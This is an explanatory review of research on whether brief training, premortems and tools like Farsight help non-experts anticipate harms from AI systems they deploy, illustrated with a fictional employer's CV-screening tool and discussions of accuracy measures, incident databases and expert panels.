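# Can brief training help non-experts foresee harms from deployed AI systems?

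## The question and how anticipation is measured

Many organisations buy artificial intelligence systems rather than build them. They use these systems to rank job applicants, answer customers or flag suspicious payments, and apply them to people the developer did not have in mind. Harm can come from faults in the software or from a poor fit between the system and its new setting, and regulators increasingly expect the organisation using the system to consider that harm in advance. This job often falls to someone with no training in AI risk, such as a personnel manager or a school head. Studies can test whether a short course or a structured exercise makes such people better at it.

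A fictional employer with 200 staff and no AI specialist is about to use a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant and passes the top scorers to a recruiter. Before the tool goes live, the head of personnel has to list what could go wrong. Her worries would have a basis in real cases. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025), a study of harms from the use of personal data, found 36 incidents from education and employment in a public database of AI failures. Those it classifies under fairness include cases involving Workday's AI and the Austrian employment service AMS. A smaller group covers systems that made unjustified claims about people, such as claims about their work potential.

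### Terms

The employer is a deployer, meaning an organisation or person that uses an AI system in its own work, not the system's developer. The EU's AI Act makes much the same distinction. Its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, exclude personal, non-professional use and refer to the developer as the provider.

A non-expert is someone without specialist training in AI risk or responsible AI, even if they are very good at their own job. The head of personnel is a non-expert, and so is a software engineer who has never studied how AI systems hurt people. Some experiments recruit such engineers.

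*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) follows Shelby and colleagues in defining harms as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". It distinguishes harms from failure modes, the recurring kinds of breakdown that lead to them. For example, the CV tool fails when it misreads an eighteen-month career gap, and the harm is that a returning parent does not get the job. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also uses probability and severity, and reserves "hazard" for the source of the risk.

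Anticipation here means naming the harms a system may cause, who would suffer them and how likely they are, before the system is used or early in its use. This combines two stages of professional risk management, which the head of personnel has to complete in one sitting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the first stage, risk identification, as finding and characterizing risks, and leaves estimating their likelihood to a later stage, risk analysis.

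Brief training lasts from a few minutes to about a day. Instruction teaches people about kinds of harm, past cases or common errors of judgement. In a premortem, people imagine that the plan has already failed and write down why. In a structured foresight exercise, a group follows fixed steps to explore consequences, such as writing scenarios or drawing a Futures Wheel, which links each consequence to further ones. Industrial safety uses similar exercises. In the Structured What-If Technique, which Ziosi and colleagues describe, a group works through guidewords such as "timing" or "amount" and asks what would happen if each went wrong.

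### Breadth and accuracy

Breadth is the number of distinct harms, kinds of harm and affected groups a person names. Accuracy is how well the named harms and stated probabilities match what happens, or match a reference list of known hazards. Either can rise while the other falls. If a head of personnel lists more harms after training than before it, her breadth has increased, but her accuracy may have fallen.

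The figures below are invented. Over the tool's first two years, ten harms become known. Recall is the share of those ten that she had named, and precision is the share of the harms she named that turned out to be real.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harms on the list | 8 | 12 |
| Of these, real | 5 | 6 |
| Recall | 50% | 60% |
| Precision | 62.5% | 50% |

The second list was 50% longer than the first. Recall rose ten points because the second list included one more real harm, but precision fell because false alarms doubled from three to six. A study that measured only the length of the list would report a 50% improvement.

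Whether the employer is better off depends on how serious each missed harm and false alarm is, which the table doesn't show. Applicants bear the harms she misses, while a false alarm mostly wastes staff time, at least until there are so many that people stop reading the list. Three extra false alarms seem worth it if the additional catch was unlawful discrimination, but not if it was a formatting fault that annoyed recruiters.

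Both measures also depend on someone's decision about what counts as a match. For example, the list might say "unfair to women" when the harm that came to light was a lower score for career gaps. A generous judge would count that as a match, which raises both recall and precision. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which checks companies' risk disclosures against 1,901 AI incidents, uses a written rulebook for such decisions. Under its rules, a passage counts if it names a harm that an AI system could cause or has caused. A lawsuit over what a company said about its AI does not count, because the alleged harm comes from the statement, not from the AI.

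### The Brier score

Recall and precision do not reflect how likely the assessor thought each harm was. The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines the score for each forecast on a yes-or-no question as (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

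Say the head of personnel makes three forecasts for the first year. She gives a 70% chance that the tool will score applicants with career gaps below equally qualified rivals, a 60% chance that a rejected applicant will file a formal complaint, and a 20% chance that applicants' data will leak. Only the first happens.

- Career gaps: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- Complaint: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36
- Data leak: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

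The average is 0.49 / 3, or about 0.16. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25.

The original formula gives different numbers for the same forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, writing at the US Weather Bureau, summed the squared gaps over every possible outcome, including the outcome that the event does not occur:

P = (1/n) Σⱼ Σᵢ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

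Here n is the number of forecasts, fᵢⱼ is the probability given to outcome j on occasion i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 otherwise. On a yes-or-no question, the squared error is therefore counted twice, once for each outcome. Scores range from 0 to 2. The three forecasts above score about 0.33, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. In Brier's example, ten rain forecasts score 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

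Both scales are in use. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses the original one for a four-year study of forecasting training, as does *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015). On that scale, a 75% forecast of something that then happens scores 0.125. On the scale Kučinskas and colleagues use, the same forecast scores 0.0625. For yes-or-no questions, a percentage improvement is the same on both scales, but an absolute difference is twice as large on the original scale.

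The score rewards honesty. If the head of personnel believes an outcome is 70% likely, she can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. However, the score is a limited measure of anticipation because it covers only the questions somebody thought to ask. A harm she does not think of gets no probability and does not affect her score.

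The questions must also be precise enough to have an answer, and "the tool may be unfair" is too vague for that. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose a template that would help: among a given group with a given exposure, how many events of a given kind occur per period? The employer might ask how many qualified applicants with a career gap, among those whose CVs the tool scores, it places below the cut-off in a year. Mengesha and colleagues designed the template to track recorded incidents, so using it to score predictions would extend their method.

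### Substitutes for outcomes

No published study appears to have checked trained people's lists of AI harms against the harms that later occurred. Researchers instead use substitute measures, which differ a good deal in the conclusions they can support.

The most common measure is the number of harms participants name. This is a fair measure of breadth if someone merges duplicates first, but it doesn't measure accuracy, for the reason the table shows. Specialists can also rate each harm for likelihood and severity. Their ratings come closer to measuring accuracy, but they are still opinions about the future, and experienced raters can disagree widely about the same harm.

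Experts can also set the correct answers in advance. Li and colleagues wrote 24 short scenarios about generative AI going wrong, had eight responsible-AI experts identify the failure in each, and then surveyed 960 people in the United States. The answer key makes responses comparable, but it tests whether people recognise a failure in a story someone else has written, whereas the head of personnel has to think of possible failures without one. The survey also asks how likely people think the failures are, but without real failure rates for comparison, those answers measure concern and cannot show whether anyone's probabilities are right.

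Confidence and self-ratings are the weakest evidence, because a participant who says after a workshop that she can now spot harms may only feel that she can. Good training might well lower her confidence by showing her how much she had missed. Li and colleagues' survey of AI literacy tests lists self-reports separately from knowledge tests and project work, and readers of training studies should also keep them separate.

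Some researchers compare the proportions of different types of harm among foreseen and recorded harms. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) finds that malicious use accounts for over 22% of the harms in an incident database, 17% of the risks that researchers describe and 4% of those that developers list in their models' documentation. The gap may reflect a blind spot, but these shares don't measure recall, the fraction of later harms that were foreseen. Developers who devote 4% of their warnings to misuse could still have named every kind of misuse that later occurred. The comparison also covers developers and researchers rather than non-experts, so it is only an analogy for the employer.

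### Why outcomes are hard to score

Checking the employer's list against what has happened after two years can make good forecasts look wrong, because a useful warning tends to prevent the harm it predicts. If the head of personnel flags career gaps and the vendor fixes the scoring before launch, the harm never happens and her entry counts as a false alarm. Her 70% forecast then scores 0.49, worse than the 0.25 she would have received for forecasting 50%. The better an employer acts on its list, the less accurate the list will look. Incident counts can instead overstate harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published figures mix harms that may have occurred with harms prevented, such as banned accounts.

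A harm that has not occurred may still occur later. Ziosi and colleagues note that many consequences of advanced models emerge only once other organisations build the models into applications and use them at scale. If the CV tool slowly narrows the range of people the employer hires, an entry predicting this could count as a false alarm in year two and a hit in year five. Predictions of rare harms are even harder to score, because two years without the harm neither confirm nor refute a forecast of 5%.

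Some harms happen but are never recorded. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and record it; the record has to reach a person who reports it; and the report has to be picked up by the database and found to be within scope. A rejected job applicant will often not detect the harm at all, because she does not know that software scored her. Sudden, dramatic harms with vocal English-speaking victims are the most likely to reach the database, and slow, diffuse ones mostly do not. The paper's example of a slow, diffuse harm is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes, which closely resembles a CV filter. The paper therefore treats database counts as a lower bound and warns against reading missing data as absence of harm.

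Unrecorded harms can distort scores enough to make successful training look like a failure. Suppose the second list in the invented table kept the five real harms from the first and added a sixth that nobody recorded. Nine harms are now on record, and each list includes five of them. Recall is 56% before and after training, while precision drops from 62.5% to 42%, even though the second list includes one more real harm.

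Even the recorded harms depend on the source. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. Definitions also differ. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the AI Act's "serious incident" requires something like a death, serious damage to property or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the CV tool discarded fifty good applicants at random, that would meet the first definition but quite possibly not the second.

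A deployer can see some things that public databases don't record. The employer could have a recruiter read a random sample of the CVs the tool rejected. This would be a modest version of the comparison between predicted and actual outcomes that, according to Ziosi and colleagues, some risk-assessment standards already call for.

### What a study needs besides a measure

Studies also differ in how closely they match the employer's task. Direct evidence comes from studies in which non-experts name the harms of an AI system. Studies of people forecasting political events or looking for hazards on a building site are analogies. They may have much better outcome data, but they don't show whether the skill carries over to AI.

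In either case, a before-and-after gain means little by itself. The head of personnel might write a longer second list simply because it is her second attempt. A control group does the same tasks without the training, which shows how much people would have improved anyway. Random assignment keeps the most motivated people from clustering in one group. Chang and colleagues cite the lack of random assignment as a weakness of earlier research on long educational courses.

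Transfer means using a trained skill on a system or task that the training did not cover. If the course and the test both use a CV tool, a longer list of harms may contain little more than those remembered from the course. A fairer test would give the head of personnel a shift-scheduling system and check whether she considers the carers who cannot work nights.

Retention is how much of a gain remains after a delay. Chang and colleagues object to one-off experiments because a single session cannot show whether training produced a lasting improvement or only briefly prompted people to think harder. The employer needs a lasting improvement because its vendor will update the tool, its managers will find new uses for the scores, and someone who took a course in March will be revising the list in November.

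## What untrained people foresee and miss

A course is useful only to the extent that it helps people foresee harms they would have missed without it. The most recent direct evidence on what untrained people foresee is an August 2025 survey by Li and colleagues, in which non-experts described the failures and harms of an AI system in their own words. But the system was a fictional chatbot called Waso, and most of the situations involved the participant using it at school, at work or at home.

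### What people name unprompted

The researchers wrote two scenarios for each of 12 failure modes, drawing on personal anecdotes and on AI incident databases, which some workshops also use as teaching material. Each scenario describes a use and a failure. In one, a bored user asks for fun places to visit nearby, and Waso replies with a real person's name, email address and phone number.

About half of the 960 participants read only a description of the AI's use and had to say what could "go wrong". The other half also read a description of the failure and judged how likely it was. Both groups then described a possible consequence. Participants did not have to match the experts' answer key. The first group's task is close to the one the head of personnel faces.

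Untrained participants mostly named faults a user can see on the screen. Poor output, such as a wordy or robotic reply, appeared in 27.8% of answers, and hallucination, meaning a false statement presented as fact, appeared in 26.7%, although only two of the 24 scenarios were meant to illustrate it. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use, careless collection of personal data, uses the developer had not foreseen, or a developer's failure to explain what its system cannot do, although two scenarios were meant to illustrate each of these.

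The consequences people described show the same gap. The table gives the most common answer for each of three scenarios and how many people gave it. Each group had about 20 members, so small differences mean little.

| What the user wants | Harm the researchers had in mind | Top answer, failure not shown | Top answer, failure shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice about a boundary fence | Legal trouble | Legal trouble (14) | Legal trouble (17) |
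| Fun places to visit nearby | Disclosure of personal details | Lost productivity (8) | Disclosure (10) |
| Research on a current event | Loss of copyright | Academic penalties (11) | Financial loss (8) |

People foresaw the trouble bad legal advice could cause without being shown any. Few thought of the privacy breach beforehand, but they recognised it once they had read about it. In the third scenario, Waso reproduces long passages from a paywalled article, and copyright was not a common answer even after people had read that.

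Li and colleagues attribute this to experience. Of their participants, 93% used generative AI, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew survey. Regular users often see wrong answers, but not where the training data came from. The few non-users in the sample raised data collection more often. If this explanation is right, familiarity with a tool will not be enough for people to foresee the harms they now miss. It may help even less with a CV filter than with a chatbot, because a recruiter sees only the applicants who scored well and so never sees the tool's worst mistakes.

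Finding a failure plausible is also easier than thinking of it. Participants who read descriptions of failures rated those caused by people's use of the system as especially likely. Everyone who read about pupils handing in AI-written essays called it "very likely". Yet participants who had to think of failures themselves seldom mentioned malicious use. The researchers acknowledge that the scenarios may partly explain this, because most of them cast the participant as the user, and people may be slow to imagine themselves causing harm.

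A concrete situation seems to help people foresee harms a good deal, even without training. Before presenting the scenarios, the survey asked for opinions on AI's impact in general, and 42.9% of the explanations contained only positive remarks. The harms mentioned were mostly broad, such as job losses (12.8%), environmental damage (11.6%) and a loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4%). Given a scenario, the same people described injuries, legal trouble and lost money. This was not a controlled comparison, since the two questions differed and everyone answered the general one first. Still, if a course evaluation has the trained group work through a case and gives the control group an abstract question, the case alone could produce the gain.

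Scenarios may also lead people to rate risks as more likely. Tolsdorf and colleagues (2025) had earlier surveyed people about chatbot risks drawn from a published taxonomy, and participants rated most of them unlikely, apart from unhelpful output and misinformation. Participants in the Waso survey rated most of the failures and consequences likely. Li and colleagues suspect that a story makes a risk easier to imagine. Without real failure rates, it is unclear which group was more accurate.

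### What more people add

If one person misses a harm, another might catch it. *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) studied this with algorithms used by US government bodies. For each algorithm, five online workers rated how far they agreed that it could have negative effects on society and explained their ratings. The researchers discarded explanations that gave no real reason, which left 2,560 for 745 algorithms. They then used software to sort the explanations by topic and merged the results by hand into 21 topics. The workers wrote between June 2019 and January 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

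One worker raised 3 topics on average, two raised 5 between them, three raised 6.5, four raised 7.8 and five raised 8.7. Each extra worker added fewer topics, from 2 for the second to 0.9 for the fifth.

These numbers overstate the gain in harms identified, because many of the topics are not harms. They include "positive", "neutral" and "efficiency", as well as areas of life such as education. Five workers raised eight topics about a tool that estimates the economic effects of climate change, but only bias and privacy were concerns about the algorithm itself. Across all the tools, each extra worker added about 0.3 of a topic from the group that covers bias, privacy and harmful results. In a small follow-up check, the number of topics raised from that group seemed to level off at five workers, but the group contains only three topics, so the number had little room to grow. The plateau may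 reflect how coarsely the researchers sorted the answers more than the point at which a crowd runs out of ideas.

Barnett and Diakopoulos acknowledge that the crowd may have supplied many answers without real diversity. Their study is direct evidence that several non-experts foresee a wider range of harms than one does, but not that they are more accurate.

Some of the crowd's additions were valuable, though. One tool identified factories at elevated risk so that inspectors could visit them. Crowd workers pointed out that employees could lose their jobs, health insurance and peace of mind if a factory were closed needlessly, which a designer thinking about safety could easily miss.

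The crowd raised some of the ethical concerns in a published taxonomy, namely biased data and unfair outcomes, but missed opaque reasoning, large-scale social change and the question of who is accountable. This is partly because the workers saw only a short description of each tool and nobody asked them about accountability.

This suggests that the employer would do better to ask a few colleagues than to rely on one person, though answers from five people in the same office may overlap more than answers from five strangers. A recently rejected applicant might add more than a fifth manager would, but the study did not compare different kinds of raters.

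### What the question brings out

The wording of the question also affects which harms people name. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 295 US adults choose a task for a present or future AI system, then asked them about harm from misuse or unintended effects and, separately, from the system doing the task badly. Participants gave rather different answers to the two questions.

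| Harm named | Misuse or unintended effects | Poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Financial disturbance | 16.3% | 20.7% |
| Physical harm | 12.9% | 23.7% |
| Manipulation of people | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Misinformation | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| Mental harm | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Loss of data security or privacy | 10.5% | 3.1% |

A survey that asked only about poor performance would have missed manipulation almost entirely. Some of the difference may come from people not wanting to repeat an answer they had just given. The percentages are also approximate, because GPT-4 sorted about three quarters of the answers and its agreement with the human coders was good but far from perfect. Still, the gap between 12.9% and 1.0% is too large to be explained by occasional coding errors. At least some non-experts can name misuse when a question points them towards it, so the absence of malicious use from the answers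 in the Waso survey may partly reflect what people were asked.

Only 1.7% of participants said they could think of no harm from misuse, and 3.7% said so for poor performance. They also raised some concerns that Mun and colleagues regard as complementary to experts' taxonomies, such as a loss of trust in institutions. One participant worried that a failing medical AI system would make people trust doctors less. These results are direct evidence that untrained people can foresee a broad range of harms, but the systems were imaginary and participants chose the tasks themselves, whereas the head of personnel has to assess a product that someone else has chosen.

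### What a list leaves out

Separate questions amount to a short checklist, and people using a checklist tend not to notice what is missing from it. In the classic demonstration, *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine faults, mischief and "all other problems". Some participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Others did the same after the researchers had removed three branches.

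People with the full diagram assigned 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and about 8% to "all other problems". People whose diagram lacked those three branches should therefore have assigned about 47% to other problems, but they assigned 14%. Removing the battery, fuel and engine branches instead should have raised the figure to 61%, but participants gave 23%. In both cases, participants failed to account for most of the failures covered by the missing branches. Professional mechanics made the same kind of mistake, so knowing about cars was not enough to prevent it.

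When the starting system was removed from the diagram, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, perhaps because some participants counted starter faults as battery faults. That would be a reasonable way to use an incomplete diagram, but it would not help someone who needs a list of causes, because the list would still omit the starter.

The experiment is only an analogy for AI assessments, since its participants divided up probabilities instead of naming harms, and cars fail in familiar ways. But its lesson for checklists seems fairly strong. If the vendor gives the head of personnel a form with rows for accuracy, security, data protection and "other", she will probably fill in the first three carefully and write little under the fourth, which is where discrimination against people with career gaps would have to go. Writing her own list before she opens the form would give her some protection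 against such omissions.

In the same experiments, people also gave a cause more weight when the diagram split it into two branches instead of showing it as one. A form with four rows on data protection and one on discrimination may likewise lead the person filling it in to focus more on data protection, whatever the real risks are.

If researchers testing checklist training score participants only on harms that appear on the checklist, the training will look successful even if it makes people less likely to think of other harms. A fair test has to include some harms that the checklist leaves out.

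### Are experts the right yardstick?

When specialists' judgements are used in place of outcomes, it matters how much the specialists agree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of this. It was a Delphi study, in which panel members answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years.

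The study counted answers about who is vulnerable and who is responsible as a consensus only when at least 90% fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% matched it exactly. The experts agreed most about extremes. Where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The scale may partly explain this, because its top category groups together strong opinions of different strengths.

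They broadly agreed that users and "affected stakeholders" are the most vulnerable. The second group includes people who never use the system but are subject to its decisions, such as the employer's applicants. They gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The public gave similar answers in the Waso survey, where 48.9% of participants named regulators or government and 46.7% named AI companies. But these are judgments about who ought to act, which later events can't prove right or wrong.

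The experts agreed much less about severity. On average, they put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments add no further safeguards. Catastrophe meant, for example, a financial loss of more than $100 billion. But individual experts differed sharply on how likely the worst outcomes were, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend. They also disagreed about priorities. When each expert picked three top concerns, the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in only 26.8% of the selections. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity.

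Even perfect agreement would not make the estimates accurate. If every expert gave a 20% chance to a kind of event that happens 5% of the time, the unanimous estimate would be four times too high. Repeated rounds can clear up misunderstandings, but they can't add evidence that nobody has. Saeri and colleagues, whose panelists are risk specialists without a record of successful forecasting, note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers. The panel's estimates match those on forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten, and the five-year period they cover does not end until 2030.

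The study's severity scale is also wrong for a small employer, because a "substantial" financial loss starts at $1 million. The head of personnel needs to foresee that a qualified applicant could lose a job because of a career gap, but that harm would rate near the bottom of the scale.

Experts are more useful for checking the breadth of a non-expert's list of harms than for checking her probabilities. The 24 categories come from a review of 74 earlier frameworks containing 1,725 risks, and a non-expert who compares her list with them may well find a kind of harm she missed. Scoring her probabilities against the panel's averages would only show whether she agrees with the panel.

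Experts can disagree even on the simpler task of classifying failures. Eight experts, seven of them students, checked the 24 Waso scenarios, with four experts reviewing each one. In three scenarios, at least two of the four rejected the researchers' explanation of what had gone wrong. In four others, at least three had first chosen a different failure mode that the researchers then accepted as also plausible. A trained participant whose answer differs from the answer key on one of these seven scenarios is not clearly wrong.

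## Controlled experiments on foreseeing harms from AI systems

Surveys can show which harms untrained people miss, but it takes an experiment to show whether training helps them miss fewer. Only a few researchers have run such experiments with AI systems, and most let participants use an aid while listing harms. This measures how well people work with the aid. To measure what they have learned, researchers have to remove the aid and test them on a different system. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) came closest to doing this in *FARSIGHT*.

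### The Farsight experiment

Farsight is a tool for people who build AI applications by writing prompts, which are plain-language instructions for a language model. It finds news reports of AI incidents that resemble the application. It also uses a language model to suggest possible uses, the people each use would affect and the harms they could suffer. Users explore and edit the suggestions in a branching diagram. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, has no diagram. The researchers compared both with a written guide, which combined Microsoft's questions for thinking about harm with a published list of 20 kinds of harm.

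The 42 participants worked at Google, in roles such as software engineer, product manager and linguist. On average they rated their experience with responsible AI at 2.55 out of 5. Most were therefore probably non-experts, though they knew far more about AI than a typical head of personnel. Each person went through three steps:

1. They spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an email summarizer without help, writing down who would suffer each harm and how.
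2. They learned to use one of the three aids, did a small prompt-writing exercise and listed harms from a classifier that detects toxic text. This step lasted up to 25 minutes.
3. They spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an article summarizer, again without help.

The result is the difference between the first list and the third.

| Aid used in step 2 | People | Average change in harms listed |
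|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | 14 | +3.00 |
| Written guide | 14 | −0.14 |

Both increases were statistically significant. Specialists also rated how likely and how severe each harm was, and the average ratings did not change significantly in any group.

Practice probably does not explain the gain, because the guide group was also listing harms for the third time and its lists did not grow. However, three of its members listed fewer harms than at the start, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide had tired them. If so, the comparison overstates the software's benefit. No group practised on the toxicity classifier without an aid, so the experiment cannot show what 25 minutes of unaided practice would have achieved.

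This is direct evidence that a short exercise can increase the number of AI harms people name on their own. It is weaker evidence that an exercise would do the same for deployers' staff. Wang and colleagues call for tests with people who know less about AI, such as teachers and writers.

### From faults to people

Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers classified their approaches. At first, most started from technical faults, such as a wrong summary or insecure data storage. After practising, more started from a situation, such as a student using the article summarizer for an assignment, and asked who could get hurt. One participant described moving from protecting the AI company to considering the people who use its product.

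All three aids encouraged this shift, Farsight most of all. They also led more people to think about high-stakes uses, such as medicine and law, and about people who never use the system. The two software versions prompted more thoughts about misuse and harms that lead to further harms than the guide did.

This change could matter more to an employer than two or three extra entries. In Li and colleagues' survey, untrained people mostly named faults that a chatbot user would see on the screen. A head of personnel who starts from faults will write that the tool may misread a CV. If she starts from the applicants, she may also notice people the tool would hurt even when it works correctly, such as a parent returning to work who is marked down for a career gap that the tool read accurately.

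Some of Farsight's suggestions covered uses that the developer might not have planned. For the toxicity classifier, it sometimes suggested that a personnel department could use it to screen job applicants, which participants usually found unexpected. One participant then reasoned that the classifier might wrongly reject people from under-represented groups and so damage the company's efforts to hire them. Other suggestions seemed far-fetched, such as scammers using a maths tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims, but some participants found even those useful for getting started.

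The written guide also changed how people approached the task, but they did not list more harms, so counting harms alone would not have shown any effect. Tiredness may have cancelled out the benefit, or thinking about people may bring different harms to mind but not more of them.

### How firm the gain is

With 14 people per aid, a few unusually productive participants could noticeably shift an average. The researchers tested whether each group's change differed from zero, but not whether the groups' changes differed from each other. A significant increase in one group and no significant change in another do not prove that the first aid was better. However, the gap between the software and the guide is about 2.6 to 3.1 harms, so a direct test might well have confirmed it.

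The assignment to groups was also not fully random. Wang and colleagues struggled to find enough people who were free for 90 minutes, so they added one-hour sessions, in which everyone practised with Farsight or Farsight Lite. All 14 people in the guide group had signed up for the longer session. The groups were therefore less comparable than simple random assignment would have made them, although people with less free time may not be any better at foreseeing harm.

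The experiment shows some transfer, because participants practised on a classifier and then assessed a summarizer. But they had also assessed a summarizer at the start, less than an hour earlier. The same kinds of omission matter in summaries of emails and articles, so a scheduling system or a CV filter would have been a harder test. Researchers in some other fields have tested participants again after a delay, but nobody did so here.

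The finding that the harms were no less likely or severe than before has the weakest support. Seven people with experience of responsible AI, including four of the paper's authors, rated the harms on four-point scales. Three of them rated each harm, without knowing which aid its writer had used. Their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

Kappa is the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce:

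κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned the same mix of answers to items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two raters each call 70 of 100 harms likely and 30 unlikely. By chance alone, we would expect them to both call 49 harms likely and 9 unlikely, for a total of 58 agreements. If they actually agree on 64, that is 6 more than chance out of a possible 42, so kappa is 6/42, or about 0.14. Wang and colleagues found agreement this low even with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two ratings are close.

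One participant wrote that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation. The three raters scored the likelihood of this harm 1, 4 and 3, and its severity 1, 3 and 4. With ratings this inconsistent, the quality of the lists could have risen or fallen without a visible change in the averages. The experiment therefore provides evidence of an increase in the number of harms named, but very little evidence about accuracy. It is also uncertain whether participants named a wider range of harms, because three extra harms could all be of the same kind.

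### With the aid and without it

All 28 participants in the 90-minute sessions then assessed a maths tutor with a second aid, which let the researchers compare two aids used by the same person. Participants listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. This difference is larger than the gain in the unaided lists but less impressive, because Farsight suggests possible harms itself, and participants could fill their lists by selecting the ones they agreed with and would report to colleagues.

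The same problem affects the study of *BLIP*, a searchable catalogue of harmful consequences of digital technology, which a language model extracted and summarized from magazine articles. Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) asked nine computer science researchers to list undesirable consequences of the technology they worked on, which was social media, voice assistants or virtual reality. Participants first wrote down what they already knew, then searched the web, then used the catalogue, adding only new consequences at each stage.

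| Stage | Average minutes | New consequences | Areas of life covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 7.5 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Web search | 8.2 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| BLIP | 10.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

The areas of life are ten broad categories, such as health, politics and the economy. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, which probably put BLIP at a disadvantage because participants had already given the obvious answers. But copying an entry from the catalogue counted as a new consequence. The result shows that BLIP gave these researchers more new material than about eight minutes with a search engine had. Participants never did a further task without the catalogue, so it is unknown whether they became any better at anticipation.

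Even so, BLIP seems to have helped some people consider more kinds of risk. One participant had written more than five papers on social media and mental health. Working from memory and from the web, this person listed mainly health risks, and added privacy, the economy and freedom of speech only after opening the BLIP catalogue. A head of personnel who knows employment law well could similarly focus on discrimination and overlook other harms.

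BLIP's entries also have some basis in reported events, while a language model's suggestions may have none. But when Pang and colleagues checked 50 of BLIP's summaries against the original articles, only 42 were accurate.

Specialists face a similar choice between thinking up harms and checking suggestions. In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) built a system that generates examples of harm from a description of a planned AI use. It works through common kinds of problematic AI behaviour and writes descriptions for different groups of people. In interviews, nine responsible-AI professionals said that the system had raised harms they thought they would otherwise have missed. They disagreed about whether to use it at the start or as a later check, and noted that it could replace imagining harms with the demanding task of reviewing them.

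Using such a tool as a later check seems safer for the employer, because people easily overlooked the missing branches in Fischhoff and colleagues' fault diagrams, but the interviews do not test this and they involved specialists. *RiskLens* (2026) groups AHA!, BLIP and Farsight as tools for anticipating harm, and *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) applies similar help to group sessions.

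A medical experiment offers a way to separate the effect of an aid from the effect of learning. In *Tool and Trainer* (2025), participants trained in cancer diagnosis and then diagnosed 30 cases. The researchers randomly varied whether participants had AI help during training and, independently, whether they had it during the 30 cases. Among participants who diagnosed the cases without help, comparing those who had trained with AI to those who had trained without it isolates what the AI-assisted training taught. A second study gave some people AI help for the first 15 cases and removed it for the last 15, to see whether simply using the tool was enough to teach them.

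Diagnosis is only an analogy for foreseeing harm, because each diagnostic case has a correct answer, but the same experimental design could easily be used here. Half of a sample of managers could practise with Farsight and the other half without it. Half of each group could then assess a new system with the tool, and half without it. If managers did better only while they had the tool, an employer would do well to buy the tool and skip the course.

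### Whether people make the effort

Unlike participants in an experiment, who have agreed to spend an hour thinking about harm, employees often have other priorities. Before testing Farsight, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI typically considered harms while writing prompts, compared with three of the four who had such expertise.

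In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed this lack of interest inside a technology organisation that was trying hard to overcome it with a governance team, templates, training materials and personal coaching. Over several months in 2023, they spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions and interviewing staff.

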